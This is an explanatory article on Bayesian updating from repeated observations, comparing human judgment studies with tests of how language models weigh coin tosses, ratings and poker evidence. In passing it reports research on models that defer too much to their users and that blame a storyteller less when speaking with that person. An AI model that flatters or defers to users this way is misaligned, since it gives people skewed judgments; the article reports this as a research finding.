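# How language model agents combine repeated tool results into beliefs and decisions

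## How repeated observations should be combined

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and then acting again. The tool may be a search engine, a test suite, a database or a laboratory instrument. Many tasks give the agent several results that bear on one question, as when it runs an unreliable test six times or measures the same compound on four different days. The agent has to combine these results into a belief and use that belief to make a choice. It can go wrong by changing its belief too much after one striking result, or too little after a long run of modest results that all agree. To tell whether it has made either mistake, we need to know what it should have believed. Probability theory gives the exact answer in simple cases, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how far people depart from it.

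### The loop, and where to look for a belief

In a typical agent, the model writes a call that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Each result is an observation.

Roboticists describe their machines with a similar cycle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls it see, think, act, and notes that each action influences the observations that follow. The same is true of a software agent. If it decides after the first measurement, it never collects the later ones that might have corrected it. (When to stop collecting is a separate problem that depends on what another call costs.) But a robot typically has a filter, a dedicated component that merges sensor readings over time into a single estimate. A plain language model agent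 has only its growing text. Unless its builders add some kind of ledger, nine readings of one quantity are scattered among other tool output, and the model has to combine them again each time it acts.

A belief here is a probability or estimate that the model holds, and researchers can measure it in three ways. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "heads" and "tails", just before it answers. They can ask the model to state a number. They can also infer the belief from what the agent does, such as which candidate it picks or whether it pays for another test.

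An agent's stated probabilities can differ from the beliefs inferred from its actions, and research on people suggests why. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) compared stated probabilities with beliefs inferred from bets. People who knew a lot about football preferred to bet on their own football predictions rather than on a lottery to which they had, in effect, assigned the same chance of winning. Their bets reflected how competent they felt as well as how likely they thought the outcome was. Attitude to risk also affects bets. In an example from *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015), the same pattern of bets fits a belief of 73% if the bettor is indifferent to risk, but only 60 to 65% if the bettor is moderately averse to it. So an agent that releases a bug fix after one passing test may be overconfident, or it may have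 good reason to think that a failed release would do little harm.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds

The standard for updating a belief is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The belief before the evidence is the prior and the belief after it is the posterior, and the rule connects them like this:

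posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a test passes 90% of the time when a bug fix works and 45% of the time when it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the fix works.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

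log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the first observation + log likelihood ratio of the second + ...

On this scale, called log-odds, it makes no difference what order the observations come in or whether the agent reads them one at a time or all at once. Each observation also counts in full, however many came before it. For example, each pass of that test doubles the odds, so three passes starting from even odds raise the probability to 67%, 80% and then 89%. The gains in probability shrink, but each pass adds the same amount to the log-odds.

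The simple sum requires independent observations, meaning that their errors are unrelated given the true state. If one web page copies another, the sum should include only one of them.

### Three heads in three, ten heads in seventeen

The standard experiment on this subject is in Griffin and Tversky's psychology paper *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They told students to imagine spinning a coin on a table. Unlike a tossed coin, a spun coin tends to favour one side because of slight imperfections in its rim. The students knew that this coin lands on its favoured side 3 times out of 5, but not which side that was. They then saw the results of some spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads.

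Each head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times more probable if the coin favours heads than if it favours tails. Each tail has the inverse ratio. From even odds, then, with h heads and t tails,

log-odds = (h − t) × ln(0.6/0.4)

Three heads in three spins give log odds of 3 × 0.405 = 1.22, which is odds of 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen spins also give 77%, because heads are again ahead by three. Most people find this hard to accept because three heads out of three looks like much better evidence than a 10–7 split.

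Griffin and Tversky explained the intuition by splitting the difference between heads and tails into two factors. With n spins in all,

h − t = n × (h − t)/n

They called the second factor, (h − t)/n, the strength of the evidence. It measures how far the sample leans one way, regardless of its size. The first factor, n, is the weight, or amount of evidence. Three heads in three spins have strength 1 and weight 3, while ten heads in seventeen spins have strength 0.18 and weight 17. Bayes' rule multiplies the two factors, so increasing either by a given percentage has the same effect on the log-odds.

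According to a draft of the paper, which Tversky enclosed with the 1990 report, sixteen Stanford students judged twelve samples of 3 to 33 spins, each with more heads than tails. The student with the most accurate answers won $20. The table groups their median answers by the size of the lead.

| Lead of heads over tails | Correct probability | Median answers, from smallest sample to largest |
|---|---|---|
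| 1 | 60% | 63% (2 heads in 3), 60% (3 in 5), 55% (5 in 9), 54.5% (9 in 17) |
| 3 | 77% | 85% (3 in 3), 80% (4 in 5), 66.9% (6 in 9), 59.5% (10 in 17) |
| 5 | 88% | 92.5% (5 in 5), 77% (7 in 9), 64.5% (11 in 17), 60% (19 in 33) |

Every answer within a row should be the same, but the answers fall steadily as the sample grows and the share of heads gets closer to a half. The students overreacted to small, lopsided samples, changing their beliefs more than Bayes' rule requires, and greatly underreacted to large samples that were only mildly lopsided.

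Griffin and Tversky fitted the logarithm of the students' log-odds to the logarithms of strength and weight. Someone who follows Bayes' rule would have a coefficient of 1 on both. The published paper gives 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for weight. Benjamin, in the handbook review *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, recalculated the coefficients from the published medians and got 1.02 and 0.17, but could not find the source of the discrepancy, even with Griffin's help. The 1990 draft gives 1.0 and 0.17, which agrees with the recalculation. With either pair, the students' log-odds rise much less with sample size than Bayes' rule requires. If a sample is ten times as large with the same share of heads, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds ten times as large, while a weight coefficient of 0.31 makes them about twice as large and one of 0.17 about one and a half times as large.

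### How well the human findings hold up

The pattern holds beyond one small group of students. Benjamin pooled 147 problems of this kind from 14 papers and found coefficients of 0.85 for strength and 0.41 for weight.

The size of this effect is less certain. Antoniou and colleagues replaced the imaginary coin with real ten-sided dice, which had either six white faces and four blue or the reverse. They rolled between 3 and 17 dice in front of 111 people at Durham University, who then bet real money on which kind was in the cup. After correcting for each person's attitude to risk, they found coefficients of 0.74 for strength and 0.44 for weight. They also found a smaller gap between people's answers to the smallest and largest samples that warranted the same answer. In the original study, excluding the sample of 33 spins so that the sizes match those of the dice, this gap averaged about 21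 percentage points and reached 28. In the dice experiment it averaged 6 points. The overreaction disappeared. Even after five matching dice out of five, where the correct answer is 88%, the beliefs that best fitted the bets came to only 70%.

An extreme version of the bias is sample-size neglect, in which people judge by the strength of the evidence and almost ignore its weight. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated it by asking which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15, records more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, on roughly 30% of days against 12%, because small samples stray further from one half. More than half of the respondents said "about the same", and Benjamin reports that several dozen later studies have replicated the result. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people saw cards from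 one of two decks and judged how likely each deck was to be the source. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried one mark and the rest carried another, and the proportions were reversed in the other deck. For samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, each split two to one, the correct probabilities for the more likely deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

People don't completely ignore sample size, though. When asked which hospital has more days on which every baby is a boy, most choose the smaller one.

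The older finding is general underreaction, which psychologists called conservatism. In the usual experiment, the researcher draws poker chips from one of two bags with opposite mixtures of colours, and people estimate how likely it is to be each bag. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three such experiments, in which people usually moved their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. In a typical case that Edwards later described, one bag is 70% red and the other 70% blue, and twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70 or 80%, but it is 97%. Across the problems that Benjamin pooled, people's log-odds rose only about a fifth as fast as they should have, or about two fifths as fast in the experiments that paid for accuracy.

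Griffin and Tversky thought that a single cause could explain both the overconfidence and the underconfidence in the literature. Tversky illustrated it with a letter of recommendation in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), the final report of the same project. Readers attend to how warm the letter is and give too little weight to how credible the writer is, so they are overconfident after a glowing letter from a poor judge and underconfident after a lukewarm letter from an excellent one. The chip experiments mostly used large samples with moderate majorities, so this account predicts that they would find conservatism.

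This explanation seems right about the direction of the bias but incomplete. If favoring strength over weight were the only error, people should overreact to a single draw, which has the greatest possible strength and the least possible weight. Benjamin finds that on average they underreact slightly even then. People probably make two separate errors: they update too little overall, and their updates depend more on the proportion than on the number of draws. An agent could make either error without the other, so a good test has to vary strength and weight separately.

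Agents usually receive their results one after another, but most of the experiments above showed people the whole sample at once. For experiments that showed the draws in sequence, Benjamin estimates a weight coefficient of 0.77, close to the 0.81 for strength. People still updated their beliefs too little overall, and the estimate rests on only five papers, but it suggests that neglect of sample size depends partly on how the evidence arrives.

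### Averaging noisy measurements

Tools often return numbers instead of heads or tails, and here too each observation should be weighted by how much information it carries. Suppose an agent is looking for the compound with the highest yield. From experience with similar compounds, it expects a true yield of about 80, with a standard deviation of 5 between compounds. Single readings from its instrument scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. Compound A has one reading of 95, and compound B has nine readings that average 88. The agent has to decide which compound is likely to have the higher true yield.

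If both the true yields and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the readings. Each gets a weight of one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior's weight is 1/25 = 0.04 and a single reading's is 1/100 = 0.01. For compound A,

(0.04 × 80 + 0.01 × 95) / 0.05 = 83.0

Nine independent readings together have a weight of 0.09, so for compound B,

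(0.04 × 80 + 0.09 × 88) / 0.13 = 85.5

B is the better bet, although its average is seven points lower than A's only reading. The prior is worth as much as four readings, so A's one reading moves its estimate only a fifth of the way from 80 towards that reading, while B's nine readings move its estimate nine thirteenths of the way towards their average. An agent that ranks compounds by their raw averages will favour the ones it has measured least, because chance affects those averages most.

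A reading of 95 is still not a bad sign for A. The chance that B is better is about 69%, so A still has a substantial chance of being the better option. Three readings averaging 95 would raise A's estimate to 86.4 and put it ahead of B, whereas a single reading would have to be about 108 to put A ahead.

The prior strongly affects the answer in this example, and people also tend to underuse priors. In another study in the draft that Tversky enclosed, students learned that a coin was nine times as likely to favour heads as tails, and then saw five heads in ten spins. An even split is not evidence for either direction of bias, so the probability that the coin favours heads should stay at 90%, but the median student's answer was 60%.

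### When an extreme result should win

An agent should weigh results by how informative they are, not just count them. Counting works for the coin because every spin is equally informative, but tool results seldom are. Suppose five weak checks each favour the hypothesis that a fix works, with a likelihood ratio of 2 apiece. Together they multiply the odds that it works by 2⁵ = 32. Then one thorough test gives a result that is 50 times more probable if the fix is broken. If the odds were even at the start, they are now 50 to 32 that the fix is broken, a probability of 61%. The agent should therefore side with the one thorough test over the five weak checks. A sixth weak check in the fix's favour would change the odds to 64 to 50 that it works.

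One observation can settle a question. For example, a single genuine crash refutes the claim that a program never crashes, no matter how many clean runs came before it.

How striking a result looks is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends as much on the rival hypothesis as on the favoured one. In one experiment, students saw seven heads in twelve spins and judged the probability that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the evidence was almost worthless. The correct answer was 54%, and the students' median answer was 55%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct answer rose to 95%, but the median answer was only 65%. The students seem to have considered mainly how well the spins fitted the first type of coin, and hardly at all how badly they fitted the other.

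An agent faces the same problem when one reading disagrees with all the others. Suppose eight readings of some quantity are close to 50 and a ninth is 90. The mean of the nine is about 54.4 and the median is about 50. Neither is correct in general, so the agent has to judge how the tool fails in order to choose between them.

If the instrument's errors are normal and it never malfunctions, the mean is the right summary of the readings, however odd the 90 looks. Few real instruments meet those conditions. Suppose that 1 reading in 100 is garbage, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, while the rest scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5. If the true value is near 50, a reading of 90 is eight standard deviations out and almost certainly garbage, so the estimate should stay at about 50, where the median puts it. A reading of 60 should be treated as ordinary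 noise and included in the average. Above about 68, garbage becomes the likelier explanation. Bayes' rule can therefore determine when to discard a reading, provided the likelihoods include the chance of a malfunction.

When a tool returns 50 eight times and 90 once, the 90 is sometimes the most important reading. If the readings are a program's run times in seconds, then one run in nine really was slow. The mean of 54.4 correctly gives the average time per run, while the median hides a fault worth investigating. The eight readings may also agree because a cache returned the same stored value each time, in which case the 90 may be the only fresh measurement. The agent can't distinguish these situations from the nine numbers alone. It needs to know something about the tool, and if it doesn't, it may learn more from measuring a reference sample with a known value than from taking a tenth reading.

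## Coin-flip tests of whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

Many tests of belief updating in language models use coins, because researchers can calculate the right answer after every toss. In most, the model reads a list of tosses in its prompt and predicts the next one. It doesn't call tools or make choices, so these tests measure how models interpret repeated observations but not how agents act on them.

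Griffin and Tversky's students knew that their coin had one of two biases. In tests of language models, the coin's probability of heads can usually be anything from 0 to 1, and the standard prior treats every value as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a simple formula for the probability that the next toss is heads:

prediction = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

This is the Beta-Bernoulli rule, named after the Beta distribution, which describes the belief about the coin's bias, and the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single toss. The prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one head and one tail. After 12 heads in 16 tosses, the prediction is 13/18, or 0.72, slightly below the observed 0.75. The same share of heads gives a prediction of 0.67 after four tosses and 0.745 after 100. Sample size has a larger effect on how far the next toss should move the prediction. A tail should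 lower it by almost 10 percentage points after three heads in four tosses, but by less than one after 75 in 100.

### The proposal that models already do this

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the parameters set during training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it works by Bayes' rule. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

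On this account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", and a model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well. It treats a prompt the same way:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example shifts the odds towards the right concept. The log-odds against a wrong concept grow in proportion to the number of examples, so eventually only the right one affects the answer.

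Xie and colleagues proved this under strong assumptions. The model must have learned its training distribution perfectly, and the text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a word at each step. The right concept must also be distinct enough from the others. The theorem only covers which answer is most probable, so it doesn't rule out a model that gives heads a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.72. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text learned from examples and did better with more of them, but their accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, which should make no difference.

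### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test the proposal without knowing the model's prior. They used the martingale property, which means that a belief should not be expected to move in any particular direction before new evidence arrives. Take the coin with 12 heads in 16 tosses. Another head would raise the prediction from 13/18 to 14/19, and a tail would lower it to 13/19. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

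13/18 × 14/19 + 5/18 × 13/19 = 13/18

so on average the prediction stays where it was.

If the model generates the next toss itself, that toss adds no information about the coin. So if the model generates many sequences and makes a prediction after each, the average of those predictions should equal its original prediction. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the rest. If the model's average prediction changes as it generates these results, the change is not based on any new data.

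In the coin experiment, the models read 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then continued the sequence many times, by either 25 or 100 tosses. Most models passed on the short continuations, although GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more common on the long continuations. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

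The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones, because small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. The test also can't detect a failure to learn, since a model that always answers 50% passes perfectly.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, objected that these tasks were artificial. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues see the failure as mostly temporary, though they note that a stable average alone does not prove the martingale property. The early drift could still matter for an agent, which may reread its conclusions only a few times before it acts.

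### What "approximately Bayesian" can mean

The two sides of this dispute partly disagree about words. A model could be approximately Bayesian in at least four ways:

- It settles on the right answer once it has enough examples. Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only this.
- Its predictions are consistent with one another, so that neither the order of the evidence nor its own invented data changes them on average. Falck and colleagues tested for this.
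- Its predictions are nearly as accurate as those of the exact rule. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, defend this version.
- It changes its belief by the right amount, whatever prior it started with. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too much to their users, takes the model's own stated prior and calculates what Bayes' rule would make of it.

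Chlon and colleagues accept that models fail the strict consistency test, but measure how much the failures worsen predictions. They use log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. After 256 tosses, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss higher than that of the exact rule. Guessing 50% every time gives a log loss of one bit per toss. The models' figures include a small adjustment that keeps probabilities from getting too close to zero.

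A good score after 256 tosses doesn't show much, however, since by then a program that repeats the observed share of heads would do almost as well. The small samples are more informative. With four tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the tosses, were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw share by 0.13 bits. So when the model has little evidence, its predictions are less extreme than the raw share, as they should be. But the results don't clearly show whether those predictions better match adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed counts, or half of each.

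An agent often has to decide after a few results, so reaching the right belief eventually is not much help. It needs to change its belief by the right amount after each result.

### Poor priors or short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, argued that models mostly update well but start from poor priors. They gave small open models 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing them actual tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error. Larger models were no better at this in a family ranging from 70 million to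 12 billion parameters.

To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 tosses in which the probability of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models with a version of the Beta-Bernoulli rule that gives older tosses less weight. At each toss, the rule multiplies its running counts of heads and tails by a discount γ, then adds one to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total of both counts. When γ is 1, all tosses have equal weight, as in the ordinary rule.

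The best-fitting discounts ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Instruction tuning lowered the discount for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.88 to 0.47, and for Gemma-2-2B, but raised it for Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91.

A discount of 0.47 is so severe that, after a long run of heads, a single tail would cut the predicted chance of heads from nearly 100% to 47%. Under the ordinary rule, the predicted chance after 50 heads followed by a tail would still be 96%. Overreacting this much to one result would cause trouble in an agent, and it fits badly with the conclusion that the updates are sound and the errors come from the priors.

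Someone who suspects that a coin's bias has changed should give old tosses less weight, and this coin's bias did change halfway through. But one change in 100 tosses hardly justifies a discount that removes more than three quarters of a toss's weight after two more tosses. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also found discount factors below 1 in every model tested, using dice and normally distributed numbers. Those sequences also changed halfway through, so neither study shows how quickly models discount old data when the source stays the same.

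The fading rule also shows why a correct average prediction doesn't prove correct updating. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and a predictor uses a discount of 0.47. Over a long run, its average prediction is 75%. But its individual predictions swing with the last few tosses, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the ordinary rule after 100 tosses. If a researcher averaged many runs into one curve, the two rules would look equally good. A better test changes a single toss and measures how far the prediction moves.

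### BayesBench

The most detailed of these tests is in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each model was shown 100 tosses of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and repeatedly had to predict the next toss by answering A or B. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. They asked every question twice, with the meanings of A and B swapped, and averaged the results, because models can favour one letter regardless of its meaning.

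The models usually updated their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, much like the people in Phillips and Edwards's experiments, who also updated too little. Larger models often overshot, with predictions close to 0% or 100% when the correct answer was far from either. Every prompt for a prediction included the total numbers of heads and tails, so the errors came from turning those counts into probabilities rather than from losing count.

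The wording of the question may explain some of the overshooting. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads. A model that has learned to give its best guess could put nearly all its probability on heads even if it believes, in some sense, that the chance of heads is 75%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions do not directly measure a model's internal belief.

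They also compared presenting all the evidence in one prompt with presenting one toss per message in a continuing conversation. The choice affected the smaller models more than the larger ones. The effect was largest for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average error was 26 percentage points with one toss per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all 100 in a single message. People seem to show the opposite pattern. In the experiments that Benjamin pooled, they neglected sample size less when the draws came one at a time. An agent built on a small model may do better if its software groups tool results.

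### From a hidden cause to a prediction

Agents often have to infer a hidden cause and then use it to predict something else. BayesBench tests this with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Samanta and colleagues sorted MovieLens users into four types with different tastes. The prompt gave each type's average rating for 50 films, with neutral labels in place of titles and genres. The model was then given a new user's ratings of those films and had to identify the user's type and predict their rating of one more film.

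The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

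The three largest models identified the user's type best, but their rating predictions were the furthest from the Bayesian ones. When the prompt included the type the model itself had inferred, some models predicted ratings better, but the gains were modest and uneven.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the prompt left the extra film out of the list of averages. Even a model that knew the user's type had to guess how that type would rate the film, while the Bayesian calculation used the actual figures, so some error was inevitable. But every model had the same prompt, so the missing information doesn't explain why the larger models did worse. They may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did on one side of the coin.

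BayesBench also includes two tasks with no exact Bayesian answer. The models showed a similar pull towards extremes in a medical task, where they often rated urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates from 54 to 95%. In the other task, they judged who was at fault in a social conflict, and they were less likely to blame the person telling the story when they talked with that person than when they only read the same facts.

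All seven models date from 2024, and in the coin and film tasks they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A current model that reasons at length, or an agent that can run the Beta-Bernoulli formula in code, might do much better.

### A check outside coins

Poker is a harder test because the evidence comes from another player's choices. A raise suggests a strong hand, but how strongly depends on how often that player raises with a weak one. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared these with two exact calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the actions. The model also gave bad ("trash") hands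 a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

The model changed its beliefs during play, but by three to six times too much, and the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the evidence. Other models may have the same problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the beliefs of Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss models moved further from the Bayesian answer over repeated play, and that the models often failed to turn their beliefs into good moves. Ilanyan and Jain describe Llama-3.1-70B's updates as nearly fixed in size, which would mean that a routine call shifts its belief about as much as a large raise.

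## How many observations a model's belief is worth

A prediction of 50% for heads can rest on two tosses or on 64, and new tosses should move it much less in the second case. Most coin-toss tests compare a model's prediction with the correct one, so a model can pass them without keeping track of how much evidence it has. An agent that doesn't keep track would seem well calibrated until a new result arrived, and would then change its estimate far too much or hardly at all.

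In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directly for this fault in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Griffin and Tversky make a similar distinction between strength and weight in human judgment. As in the other coin tests, the models only answered prompts.

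### How the test works

Each prompt describes a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads and gives evidence in one of two forms. A record lists the tosses in order, as a string of H's and T's. A summary gives only the counts, such as 32 heads and 32 tails. A record and a summary of the same 64 tosses contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64.

The researchers show the model 64 tosses and ask for an estimate. Then they add 16 new tosses to the same prompt, either 4 or 12 of them heads, and ask again. They repeat this with different numbers of heads in the first 64 tosses, from 16 to 48.

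Suppose the old evidence is 32 heads in 64 tosses and the new evidence is 12 heads in 16. The Beta-Bernoulli rule gives

(32 + 12 + 1) / (64 + 16 + 2) = 45/82 = 0.549

Now suppose that a model treats the 64 tosses as if there had been only 9, with the same even split. The old evidence then counts as 4.5 heads in 9 tosses, and the estimate becomes

(4.5 + 12 + 1) / (9 + 16 + 2) = 17.5/27 = 0.648

Both estimates start at 50%, but one rises by 5 percentage points and the other by 15.

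To work backwards from a model's answers to the weight of its belief, Li and colleagues fit a straight-line formula:

answer = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share of heads in the new evidence, and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the answer still depends on the old evidence, and S measures how much it depends on the new. If there are m new tosses, each of them contributes S/m. The old belief is therefore worth

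w = a / (S/m) = m × a / S

new tosses. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, Bayes' rule gives a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64, as it should be. When Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model, read summaries and estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, a was 0.23 and S was 0.42. That makes w about 9.

Some models squeeze all their answers towards 50%. This shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore w, stays the same. Qwen3.5-397B's slopes are smaller than those of an ideal observer who had seen only 9 tosses (0.33 and 0.59), but in nearly the same proportion.

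### The same tosses as a record and as a summary

Li and colleagues asked for the estimate both as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and as the percentage probability that the next toss would be heads. Both questions have the same Bayesian answer. The table shows how many observations the 64 tosses were worth, and every figure should be 64.

| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
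|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | too few usable answers | too few usable answers | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Written-out records were worth 20 to 53 observations, so every model gave them too little weight and new tosses too much. Summaries were worth 9 to 151 observations. Larger models did no better. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 both in the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and in those with 27 to 32 billion, and by a factor of 2.5 in the three largest.

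Comparing matched estimates shows the problem without any line-fitting. Li and colleagues paired prompts containing a record with prompts containing a summary when a model's next-toss estimates for the two agreed to within 2 percentage points. They then measured how much higher the model's estimate was after 12 heads in 16 new tosses than after 4 heads in 16. The gap should be about 10 points. In Qwen3-8B it was 12 points after a record but 26 after a summary. In Qwen3.8-27B it was 11 points after a record but only 4 after a summary. Of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B had the right gap after both, but when asked about the next 100 tosses, it gave a summary five times the weight of a record.

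Sample-size neglect is clearest in the smallest models. When a summary reports 64 tosses instead of 8, the weight should be eight times as large. With the next-toss question, it rose only from 6 to 11 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 13 in Gemma-3-12B, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 24 to 19. These three models used the proportion of heads in the summary but made little use of the total. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight rose too much, from 8 to 108.

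An average weight can also hide two different kinds of answer. After reading a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses. Many of its other answers used the new tosses. The weight of 100 in the table averages all of these answers, so a person who asked the model once might see either no update or a large one.

The layout of the prompt also affects how strongly models react to new observations. In another version of the test, Li and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to H as the next letter. When the 16 new tosses appeared on a separate line after a record of 64, the models overreacted to them. The slope S should have been 0.20, but it was 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the same tosses continued on the same line as the record, S fell to 0, 0.08 and 0.18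 respectively. Splitting the old record into eight labelled sessions reduced its weight from 28 to 9 in Qwen3.8-27B and from 4 to about zero in Qwen3-8B, but caused no such fall in Llama-3.1-8B. An agent usually receives each tool result in a separate message, which looks more like the layouts that made models overreact.

Agent software often replaces old tool results with a summary to save space. These results suggest that doing so can change how firmly a model holds a belief, even if its current estimate stays the same. The change goes in different directions in different models, so there is no simple correction. Li and colleagues had tried to predict the results for the models with 27 to 32 billion parameters from those of the smaller ones. Five of their six predictions that the form of the evidence and the wording of the question would matter were confirmed. Their predictions about how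 these would matter came true in only three of the eight cases they could check.

### Whether models keep a count

Li and colleagues suggest that the models reread the text and form a new estimate each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. The weight of a belief would then depend on what the model recovers from that rereading. This would explain why the wording of the question matters, since a different question can lead the model to draw on different parts of the text.

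To test whether Llama-3.1-8B carries a running count forward, the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so those 16 could have carried the count. But the record's weight fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, less than the 6.6 of an ordinary 16-toss record. In another experiment, the researchers copied a model's internal activations from the end of a long record to the end of a short one. The short record gained no weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, it remained worth about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long record.

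In a third experiment, the researchers changed the models' beliefs without changing the text. They added a pattern to the models' activations that shifted the prediction as much as a real difference between records would. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 new tosses removed at least 88% of this artificial shift, while the effect of a real record fell by only 58%. Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. A passage of the same length about a town library left the shift in place in both models, so the new evidence, rather than the added length, removed it.

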